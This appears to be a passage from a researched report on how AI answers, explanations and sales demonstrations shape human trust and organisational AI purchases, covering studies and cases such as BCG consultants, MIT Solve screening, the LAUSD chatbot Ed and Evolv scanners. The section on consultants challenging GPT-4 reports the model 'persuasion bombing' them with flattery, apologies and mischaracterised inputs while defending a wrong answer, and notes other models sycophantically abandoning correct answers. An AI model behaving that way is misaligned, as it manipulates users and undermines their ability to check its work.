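The confidence that the average reader showed in that study would therefore be justified for a model that is right about 80% of the time on the questions people ask it. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly. A reader who is 80% sure of answers from a model that is right 95% of the time trusts it too little. But people may also have more confidence in newer models, and a model would then have to be more accurate to justify it.

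AI advice can be useful even when it is much less accurate than that. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people working alone got 70.2% of questions right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. If people responded the same way however often Claude was right, its advice would improve their scores overall as long as it was right more than about 55% of the time. With advice that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 80% of questions right, though they would get 90% right if they always followed it.

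But a reader cannot tell from average accuracy which answers to check. Even a model's internal confidence is an imperfect guide. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews research in which scores for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Accuracy can also be lower on the difficult questions a director most wants help with, as it was for GPT-4o mini on trivia questions where its confidence was low.

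A long document needs much higher accuracy than a single answer does. Deloitte's report had at least 138 footnotes. If each of 138 footnotes independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 25%. A reader could justifiably trust any one of them and still expect to find a mistake somewhere in the report.

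## Are executives and other professionals affected?

Most experiments on AI explanations and answers used online volunteers or students, who lose little by being wrong. A hospital director has dealt with suppliers for years, is responsible for the result and can ask colleagues for advice. Any of these differences could weaken the effect of a persuasive presentation. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus, and the stakes of a hospital contract are much higher.

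But neither experience nor high stakes will help much if the director cannot check the product. Advisers help most when they form their opinions separately. Suppose a director and four advisers each have a 30% chance of misjudging a product. If their mistakes are independent and they decide by majority, the group will be wrong about 16% of the time. If one staged demonstration misleads either all five or none of them, the group will be wrong 30% of the time, and their agreement will make the director more confident. A manager may also have motives that a volunteer lacks, such as wanting to be the person who brought AI into the organisation.

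### Forecasting a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices of the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the others discussed the share with peers.

The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

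The accuracy result is weaker than a sample of 300 people suggests, because everyone forecast the same share over a month, so the result depends on very few price movements. If the price had moved differently, the same forecasts could have led to the opposite conclusion about AI. Suppose the executives' average first forecast was $120, and that it rose to $125 after ChatGPT and fell to $118 after discussion. If the price ends at $110, ChatGPT has increased the error from $10 to $15 and discussion has reduced it to $8. If the price ends at $135, ChatGPT has reduced the error from $15 to $10 and discussion has increased it to $17.

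Nvidia was also an unusual choice. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, explains that the researchers picked it because its price had risen so much, thanks to its role in powering AI. If ChatGPT simply encouraged people to expect a trend to continue, it would make them optimistic about a rising share and pessimistic about a falling one. An experiment on several shares with different histories could show whether ChatGPT has this effect or makes people more optimistic in general.

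The rise in confidence is better evidence of distortion because it doesn't depend on where the price went. Market prices already reflect most public information, so hardly anything ChatGPT could tell an executive would justify much more confidence in a forecast one month ahead. The same is true of anything colleagues could say, but talking with them seems to have made people more cautious.

The comparison doesn't show why ChatGPT had a different effect from colleagues. Colleagues can disagree, admit they have no idea or mention money they lost on a similar bet. ChatGPT's long, fluent answers might have made executives more confident, but so might the facts in those answers, which could have had the same effect in a newspaper. To separate these causes, researchers would need more groups, including one that used a search engine and one that reconsidered without help.

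### Screening applications for funding

Evaluators who decide which projects to fund are closer to the director's position, because they approve or reject a proposal based on what its promoters have written. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds start-ups working on social problems. 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real applications to a competition on fairer access to health care to send to outside reviewers.

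Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: with no AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the application, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. Some criteria were largely factual, such as whether the start-up had at least a prototype. Others required judgement, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

The evaluators passed 68% of applications on their own, 62% when they saw GPT-4's recommendations without reasons, and 57% when the recommendations came with reasons. The table shows pass rates by GPT-4's recommendation.

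| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Most of GPT-4's influence came from the recommendation itself. Written reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended failing an application on a matter of judgement. In those cases, they lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 percentage points. An evaluator can check whether an application includes a prototype, but has nothing to look up to check a claim that the whole proposal is too vague. This fits the laboratory finding that explanations reduce overreliance mainly when people can easily check them.

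Evaluators agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time in the human-only condition, 73% when given bare recommendations, and 75% when also given reasons. The reasons had a much larger effect on one kind of rejection than on overall agreement.

In both accounts of the experiment, adding reasons to the recommendations made evaluators follow GPT-4 more without improving their selections. *The Narrative AI Advantage* credits only the recommendations without reasons with improving the quality of the selected projects, while Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that evaluators did better with AI help than without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons.

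A later version of the paper compares the decisions with an expert panel's verdicts. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that the reasons substantially increased wrong rejections, in which evaluators turned down projects that the panel would have advanced. Wrong approvals fell, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone.

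Whether fewer wrong approvals are worth more wrong rejections depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that, in 100 applications, the reasons prevent six wrong approvals and cause four wrong rejections, so the evaluators make two fewer mistakes overall. If a wrong approval wastes one hour of a reviewer's time and losing a good project is as bad as wasting ten, the reasons save six hours but do as much harm as wasting forty. A hospital that would be stuck with bad software for years might consider a wrong approval worse than a wrong rejection.

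Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported a larger difference in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from ESSEC Knowledge, part of a French business school. When GPT-4 recommended failing a project that experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw reasons. Human oversight matters most in these cases. But GPT-4 recommended failing only 28 of the 48 applications, and experts cannot have rated all of those highly, so a few projects may account for much of the difference.

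The tendency to reject also partly reflects the AI's setup. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications, so the researchers required a confidence score of at least 75% on every criterion. GPT-4 passed only 42% of applications as a result, far fewer than people passed on their own. A more lenient AI might have led evaluators to approve more. GPT-4's reasons did not increase approvals, but evaluators were already passing 88% of the applications it favoured, so there was little room for an increase. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a supplier's explanations, which nearly always argue for approval.

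Wright and Okoone both describe the 228 evaluators as experienced, but 156 of them were students or recent graduates. The other 72, the experts, were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The AI affected the two groups about equally in most comparisons. The main exception was when GPT-4 recommended passing an application and gave reasons, which increased approvals mostly among the non-experts. With only 72 experts, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in the other comparisons, but there is no sign that the experts were unaffected.

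Conditions may have mattered more than expertise. Evaluators had two and a half minutes per application. With more time, they might have read past the AI's reasons to the application itself. Records of their mouse clicks are weak evidence for this. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing a project on a factual criterion, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to pass the project anyway. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the AI, so the clicks don't prove that closer reading led them to override it.

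### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The management consultants in the study that introduced the term "jagged frontier" had more relevant training than most of these evaluators. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) realistic assignments and let some of them use GPT-4. About half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a job that suited the model. Those who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher.

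The other half advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands deserved investment. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. A spreadsheet seemed to favour one brand, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% for those who also had a short training session on using it.

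Training may have made the consultants overconfident, but chance could also explain the ten-point gap. With roughly 125 people in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. There is much stronger evidence that using GPT-4 at all made the consultants worse at this task. The training session taught people how to write instructions for the model, and a session on finding its mistakes might have had a different effect.

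In one experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand more often than those who did not, but graders gave their written advice higher marks, even when the recommendation was wrong. An executive who commissions such advice sees only the finished document.

Current models are far better than GPT-4 and could probably solve the clothing task. The pattern could still recur on tasks that newer models do badly, because the consultants had no reliable way to tell which of the two assignments suited the model.

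### When the consultants challenged the model

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later analysis of conversations about the clothing brands in which 72 of the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers. For example, they asked for a justification or pointed out an inconsistency.

GPT-4 usually responded with more support for its original recommendation, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about its effort, but still recommended the same brand. After further challenges, it used a wider mixture of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. It described errors as minor, displayed its calculations and in one case replied that the consultant seemed not to have provided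 any financial data.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72. Most likely, 244 used GPT-4 on the task and 72 of them challenged it. Two of the three groups given the clothing task had access to the model, which would be about 250 people, close to the figure of 244. Walsh counts 4,339 prompts in total, which may cover everyone who used the model, since that would be about 18 prompts per person for 244 people but about 60 for 72.

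If this reading is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4. That could be a bigger problem than how the model responded to those who did.

Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 attempts to validate AI answers and states that every one led to escalation. The analysis has no comparison that would show whether the AI's extra arguments changed anyone's mind. More evidence is a good response to a challenge when the original answer is right, but a consultant cannot learn much from a response that the AI would give whether its answer was right or wrong.

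The education researcher Stephen Downes also objects that the study's picture of AI is dated, since the model is from 2023, and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He argues that a language model that defends its answer when asked to validate it is only doing what people do.

His doubt about the correct answer is partly justified, because the researchers wrote the case and decided what the best recommendation was. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the same conclusion, which would be unlikely if the choice were a matter of taste. The model's age is a stronger objection. Language models can also make the opposite mistake. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to errors when users questioned correct answers. If a director tests a chatbot by asking whether it is sure, one model may defend its answer and another may apologise,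 and neither response is good evidence of whether the original answer was correct.

Steven Randazzo, who co-wrote the BCG analysis, told Walsh about pharmaceutical executives who saw little risk in adopting language models because people would remain involved in the work. Executives who reason this way approve a system partly because they expect staff to catch its mistakes. Given the BCG results, that is a poor assumption unless somebody has measured how often staff catch them.

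### Recruiters, officials and doctors

People can become less careful about checking an AI's work when the AI is more accurate. The D^3 Institute at Harvard discusses another experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a poorer one. Some reduction in effort is reasonable when a tool is reliable, but these recruiters reduced theirs so much that they lost the benefit of the better tool. A supplier's claim of high accuracy, even if true, could have the same effect on the product's users.

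Experiments with public officials are more reassuring. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result.

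This result concerns the source of advice rather than its quality. If people follow bad advice equally often from a computer and an expert, the experiment shows no special deference to computers, but the bad advice is still harmful. An official might also trust a supplier's human expert more than the software, and this comparison would not show how either affects a decision to buy.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found that prejudice affected whether people followed advice. In one experiment with ordinary citizens, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show this bias. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm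 in handling childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the citizens in other ways.

Dutch police officers were similarly selective. *'Just like I thought'* tested them with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers can catch some of the system's mistakes, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts a mistaken hunch. Similarly, a director deciding whether to approve a system might find a demonstration convincing because it confirms a plan to modernise the hospital, or unconvincing because a previous system failed.

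Doctors may be harder to mislead when an AI's answer falls within their own field. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help. Explanations could do more harm than good in some situations. The study appears to be the experiment that Xuhai Xu and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, with 153 physicians and 623 lay people. In the preprint, explanations written by a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but experienced physicians benefited in both cases.

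That contrast agrees with the finding that neuroscientists resist irrelevant neuroscience. The physicians could compare the explanation with what they knew about skin. The MIT Solve experts had no comparable knowledge about which young companies would succeed, and the consultants were working on an unfamiliar company with limited time. A director assessing software is usually in a similar position to the experts and consultants, even if he or she trained as a doctor, because a doctor can know what a tumour looks like without knowing how often a program will miss one.

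### Are people who know more about AI more cautious?

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Their 2025 paper combined data from several countries with six further studies, in which AI literacy meant knowledge of how AI works. People asked to predict the relationship expected the opposite.

People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human quality. Their preference for AI did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. The link between low knowledge and favouring AI weakened for tasks that people did not associate with human qualities. By this account, a demonstration in which AI writes a poem or comforts a patient would appeal most to viewers who know least about AI, but one in which it sorts invoices would not.

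Tully and colleagues point out that companies might benefit from marketing AI to people who know little about it, and that explaining how it works could make it less attractive. Suppliers therefore have some reason to leave a demonstration unexplained, although buyers who know too little to assess a product have the most to gain from an explanation.

However, people who are receptive to AI do not necessarily misjudge it. Their studies measured consumers' and students' interest in using AI, not whether they accepted its mistakes. People with more knowledge would also lose out if they rejected useful systems along with useless ones. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, familiarity with AI did not clearly protect people against persuasive explanations, and in the one by He and colleagues, it did not help people predict a model's choices. Knowledge may well make directors harder to impress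 without making them better at telling good products from bad ones.

### From following advice to approving a system

None of these experiments varied the demonstration of an AI system and then recorded whether someone with the authority to approve the system did so. The executives forecast a price, the evaluators screened start-ups, and the consultants and recruiters used AI in their own work. The results suggest that professional experience does not remove the influence of AI answers. They are much weaker evidence of how far a polished demonstration would change a director's decision to sign a contract after the legal department, technical staff and finance committee have reviewed it.

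An experiment with start-ups is more relevant in one respect, because it measured what businesses did after their founders saw examples of AI in use. gentic.news reports that researchers randomly divided 515 early-stage companies into two groups and showed the founders in one group case studies of other firms that had used AI successfully. Those founders' companies then used AI 44% more than the others, had 1.9 times the revenue and needed 39% less capital.

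Following the material apparently helped the founders, although a strict sceptic might have told them to ignore it because it showed them successes. The examples probably did more than impress them, since a case study also shows where in a business a tool might be useful, which is valuable even if many other firms tried the same thing and failed. Founders can also drop a disappointing tool within days. A hospital group that has signed a long contract can't leave as easily, so the benefit for start-ups doesn't carry over to it directly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who are slow to adopt AI are being prudent.

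An experiment could test approval decisions directly by showing real buyers different demonstrations of the same product. One group might see successes the supplier had selected, and another might see the product attempt a random sample of the buyer's own cases. Researchers would need to test both a good product and a poor one to see whether either demonstration helped buyers tell them apart.

A trial with real buyers would be difficult because it would need so many of them. If one demonstration raised the approval rate for a product from 50% to 61%, researchers would need about 320 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few suppliers have 640 hospital groups deciding on the same product at about the same time, and even fewer would let researchers show half of them the product's failures. Procurement staff making hypothetical decisions would be much easier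 to recruit, but they would not face the consequences of their choices.

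## What happens when organisations buy AI after a demonstration?

A purchase involves many people, and those who watch the demonstration often don't use the system later or know how to test it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI.

### From the first request to the contract

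In a full purchase, a city first publishes a request for proposals that sets out what it needs, and suppliers answer in writing. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose the top three candidates and invited them to give live demonstrations. After picking a winner, a city negotiates a contract, which in some places the council must approve.

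The demonstration comes when only a few suppliers remain, all of whom have written good proposals. A polished demonstration can easily decide the choice, because the evaluators usually have no trial results to compare. If a supplier kept its software behind a paywall, the city had to sign a contract before it could use the product. Some city employees regretted the terms they had negotiated once the system was running and its harms appeared. One city struggled to reach its supplier, then discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

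IT staff typically checked whether a product was secure, easy to set up and compatible with the city's other systems. Such reviews are based on the assumption that software does what its makers programmed it to do, so they seldom cover how often an AI system is wrong or whether it will work on the city's own data. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the supplier that it might give false information. Officials learned much of what they knew about AI from sales representatives, including through product demonstrations.

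The people who will use an AI tool may have no say in whether it is bought. Teachers interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) felt left out when their schools or districts chose AI tools. In a hospital, radiologists might not get to work with the software until the director has signed the contract.

By the time an organisation finds a product disappointing, keeping it can be cheaper than dropping it. Suppose a hospital agrees to pay $1 million a year for five years and can leave early only by paying half of what it still owes. After a year, the director finds that the software is worth only $700,000 a year. Keeping it for the remaining four years would lose the hospital $1.2 million, but leaving would cost $2 million. The director would never have bought the software knowing its value, but is now better off keeping it. Anyone looking at the supplier's customer list would see a hospital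 that used the product for the full five years.

Some buyers refuse before they purchase. One IT director asked a supplier how well its model performed and was told that this was proprietary. She refused, which she had the authority to do because her city required an AI review before any purchase. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and some went ahead although the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

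### Purchases that escape review

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition. Employees can buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, sign up for a free service or accept a donation. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, or a supplier may add AI to software the city already uses. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) likewise describes public bodies acquiring AI through cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations that don't trigger a review.

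Cities exempt small purchases because they use price as a rough measure of risk. That works for pencils, but a free transcription tool can send confidential conversations to its maker. Adrian, a pseudonymous IT leader in one of the cities, said his department often learned of such tools only after colleagues had bought them. However, the claim that cities acquire most AI this way is based on interviews, not a count of purchases.

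Informal buying can also reduce the influence of a presentation. An employee who pays for a month's subscription can use the product on real work and cancel it. One city ran a trial of a generative AI tool for $5. Formal purchasing, with its committee and scorecards, may give evaluators less first-hand experience of the product.

### What suppliers disclose in writing

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. Hundreds of suppliers have completed it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed suppliers and officials.

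Of the 39 suppliers, 21 gave no performance results, although the form asks for them. Most of these mentioned a performance measure but gave no number. Others gave a number that a buyer could hardly interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppliers were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score for this.

A blank answer isn't strong evidence of a bad product. Suppliers told the researchers that competitors could use public records laws to obtain anything a supplier wrote to a government. Many suppliers also build on another company's model and can't know what data it was trained on. If half of good suppliers and 60% of poor ones leave out their results, a buyer who was 50% confident that a supplier was good should still be about 45% confident after seeing an omission. But without those results, buyers have to rely on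 something else, and many will rely on the demonstration.

Several suppliers openly treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encouraged this. A city finance specialist said they did not care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. That is a reasonable priority, but a test result would show whether the product solved the problem better than a description of its purpose would. Even officials who received figures often did not know how to judge them. A privacy specialist interviewed by Johnson and colleagues asked how her department could know whether a reported accuracy score was good.

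### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 Alberto Carvalho, superintendent of the Los Angeles Unified School District, unveiled a chatbot called Ed at an event where a ten-year-old tried it. He called it a "personal assistant to students" and, according to Education Week (2024), promised that it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before". Ed was meant to use school records to answer questions such as what grade a child had in mathematics, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*.

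The district had already chosen the supplier in 2023, so this event cannot explain the purchase. AllHere, a Boston start-up, was known for automated messages to families, for example when a child missed school, and had little experience with AI. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* explains that AllHere competed against two other bidders and that district rules required a panel to score the bids. Reporters have described the public launch in far more detail than anything AllHere showed that panel.

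The launch was also aimed at other school systems, because AllHere and the district planned to sell them the product and share the profits. This made the district a promoter as well as a buyer. Carvalho appeared with AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, at education technology conferences that spring. Other districts might reasonably have taken his enthusiasm as a recommendation from a satisfied customer, but only a few schools were trying Ed, each with a sample of students and parents.

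In June 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff. The district said it took Ed offline because nobody at AllHere was left to supervise it. By then the district had paid about $3 million of a five-year contract worth about $6 million, according to LA School Report. The district maintains that it received what it paid for, including a website that gathers information for families in one place, and that it suffered no financial harm. AllHere never delivered other services in the contract.

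The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Smith-Griffin with fraud and identity theft in November 2024. Its press release, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, alleges that she told potential investors that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. She also allegedly claimed New York City's education department as a customer, though it had no contract with AllHere. She pleaded not guilty (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In September 2025 prosecutors asked for more time so that both sides could discuss a "potential disposition", which could mean a plea agreement. The case was still unresolved in February 2026.

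That month, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had long known Carvalho and had helped sell AllHere's technology to the district. The inquiry began with a referral from the New York prosecutors, according to *FBI scrutiny of Superintendent Carvalho, LA Unified School District began with tip* (Winton and Blume). Carvalho denies wrongdoing and has said he had no role in selecting AllHere. When he resigned on 21 June 2026, prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr, and the investigation was continuing, according to *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026).

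The false claims alleged in court concern AllHere's finances. A call to New York City's education department might have exposed them, but even a rigorous test of the chatbot would not have. A senior Los Angeles official later defended the choice of AllHere by citing favourable press articles. If the journalists had relied on AllHere's own account, several such articles would be hardly better evidence than one.

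A demonstration also couldn't show how Ed handled private data. Chris Whiteley, a former engineering director at AllHere, warned that the chatbot processed student records in ways that probably broke the district's privacy rules. An answer about a child's grade looks the same on screen whether or not the software has sent the child's records somewhere it shouldn't. EdWeek Market Brief (2024) notes that the indictment does not address his allegations.

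Much of the rest was ordinary project failure. A small company ran out of money while better-funded competitors overtook its technology, and its chatbot, Ed, would have gone offline even if it had answered every question correctly. Neither the district's reason for shutting it down nor the criminal case concerns wrong answers. Ed is therefore weak evidence that an impressive demonstration concealed a bad chatbot, though it is a good example of a buyer misjudging its supplier.

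### Evolv's weapons scanners

The dispute over Evolv Technologies is about what its product can do. The Massachusetts company sells walk-through scanners, which were in about 800 schools in 40 states by late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv claimed the scanners would detect weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and cut staffing costs by 70%.

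Evolv insisted that its scanners were weapons detectors, not metal detectors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, called this "solely a marketing distinction", as quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group. The FTC alleged that the scanners detect only metal and that harmless metal objects can set them off.

A convincing demonstration of such a scanner would be easy to stage. One person carries a gun through and sets off the alarm, and another carries keys and a phone through without setting it off. But detecting a gun is little evidence that the scanner can detect knives. In 2022 the BBC reported on tests by an American research centre for security at sports events, in which Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The published version of the results left this out, and Evolv argued that such details could help attackers.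 That is a legitimate concern, but a company can share results confidentially with a school that is about to rely on its product.

A buyer could easily have discovered the problem by having someone carry a large knife through the scanner five times. If the scanner catches such a knife 58% of the time, it will probably pass a single test, but it has only about a 7% chance of catching the knife all five times. A school learns much less from ordinary use, because it finds out about a missed weapon only if somebody discovers it later. In one school, a student got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and another student was stabbed with it. Staff can turn up the sensitivity to catch more knives, but they will then have to search more students who are carrying nothing dangerous.

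In a trial of Evolv's weapons scanners on the New York subway in the summer of 2024, police reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. The absence of guns doesn't show that the scanners missed any, since there may have been none to find. The false alarm rate was only about 4%, but there were nearly ten false alarms for every knife. The seller had been more cautious than the buyer. Evolv's chief executive had warned that subways were "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway, according to tnsafetycom.pages.dev's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*.

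The FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a settlement in November 2024, and a federal court entered the order the following month. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint accused Evolv of making "false and unsubstantiated" claims. An unsubstantiated claim is one a company makes without adequate evidence, even if it turns out to be true. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were correct.

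The FTC says Evolv may no longer make unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. A school that signed in April 2022 therefore waited more than two and a half years for the option to cancel.

Many customers did not want to cancel their contracts. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes schools and stadiums that were highly satisfied and had found weapons with the scanners. Staying is better evidence of satisfaction for schools that were free to cancel than for the hospital facing a $2 million exit fee. The scanners may also deter students from bringing weapons, which detection rates do not measure. But staff see every weapon the scanner finds and few that it misses, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of how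 many it misses.

The Evolv case involves all three kinds of problem. The FTC alleged false and unsupported claims, the published test report included only some of the results, and New York tried the product in a place its maker thought unsuitable.

### AI washing

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about the part AI plays in a product. The name comes from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts mainly when companies mislead investors, and the FTC when they mislead customers, including small businesses. The table lists four cases besides Evolv.

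| Company and authority | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not developed this ability |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders |
| Nate, shopping app (SEC and federal prosecutors, 2025) | AI completed purchases automatically | Contract workers completed them by hand |
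| Workado, detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | The detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text |

A demonstration of Nate could have looked flawless whether software or a worker filled in the order form, because the shopper got the goods either way. The difference would matter less to a shopper than to an investor, who was paying for technology that could handle a million orders without thousands of workers. A hospital might similarly be content with software that relies on people, as long as it knows who is reading its patients' scans and what will happen when the number of patients doubles.

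Workado's case is closer to selective showing. The FTC alleged that the company developed its detector for academic writing and then advertised it for text of all kinds. A customer could have seen it do well on student essays and still have bought a tool that was little better than chance on blog posts.

The FTC launched its Operation AI Comply campaign in September 2024 with five cases, and described the Evolv settlement as building on it. Enforcement continued after the administration changed in 2025. That August, the FTC sued Air AI, which had sold small businesses a system that could supposedly replace their sales staff. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against the writing tool Rytr, but that case concerned the tool's potential to produce fake reviews rather than exaggerated claims about its performance. The prosecution of AllHere's founder was still pending in 2026.

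Enforcement gives buyers limited protection because it usually comes long after the sale. Prosecutors allege that the AllHere fraud began in November 2020, four years before they brought charges. The cases also can't show how common AI washing is, since authorities pursue only a few companies and tend to choose those with the clearest evidence against them.

### What corporate buyers say

Employees sometimes exaggerate the role of AI to their own managers. Emburse's *The AI Spending Paradox* reports an autumn 2025 survey by Talker Research of 1,500 decision makers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of these, 58% said AI purchases were easier to approve than other software, and 62% said they had linked at least one software purchase to an AI initiative to get it funded.

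Emburse paid for the survey and sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits if finance directors worry about careless purchases. The survey's wording would also put a manager in the 62% for a single purchase at any time, even a database for a genuine AI project. Emburse's press release, *The AI “Trojan Horse”* (2025), describes employees who frame tools as AI "even when they are not", but the 62% figure doesn't show how many did that.

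With 1,500 respondents, chance could shift these percentages by only two or three points, but the respondents were people who had signed up to take surveys. Several other answers suggest more caution than the headline figures. Respondents most often named security and compliance as a priority when choosing new AI products (47%), and 36% had decided not to buy more AI tools because colleagues disagreed about which ones to adopt. The survey is reasonable evidence that the label "AI" helps a request succeed in many companies, but it provides no evidence that the products bought this way were worse than others.

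### Do failed purchases get too much attention?

Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that collapses than on software that saves a hospital an hour a day. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI purchases fail, and journalists report on 20% of the failures and 1% of the successes. They would write about 20 failures and nine successes, so 69% of the purchases in the news would be failures, even though only 10% of all purchases failed. Ed and Evolv are therefore examples of how a purchase can go wrong, but news coverage of such cases is not a reliable way to estimate how often purchases fail.

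Widely quoted failure rates can also mislead. Many articles in 2025 reported that 95% of corporate AI projects fail, citing *The GenAI Divide*, a report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that report, 60% of organisations had considered a specialised AI tool, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into regular use. Most of the supposed failures were therefore organisations that had never tried such a tool. About a quarter of those that tried one went on to use it regularly. For some of the others, the trial may have served its purpose by showing that the product did not suit them.

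Comparisons between pilots and full deployments have a different flaw, which is that companies mostly expand the pilots that go well. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, a study by the consultancy BCG of companies that use AI in their purchasing departments, reports that pilots underperform deployments. That gap could appear even if expanding a pilot improved nothing. If half of all pilots save 8% of costs and the other half save nothing, pilots save 4% on average. If companies then expand only the successful ones, and the savings stay the same, deployments will save 8% on average.

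There seem to be no sound figures comparing failure rates for AI bought with and without a trial. Even a large survey could overstate the value of trials if careful organisations run more of them and also negotiate better contracts. It could also make trials look useless or even harmful if organisations skip them for simple products that seldom fail.

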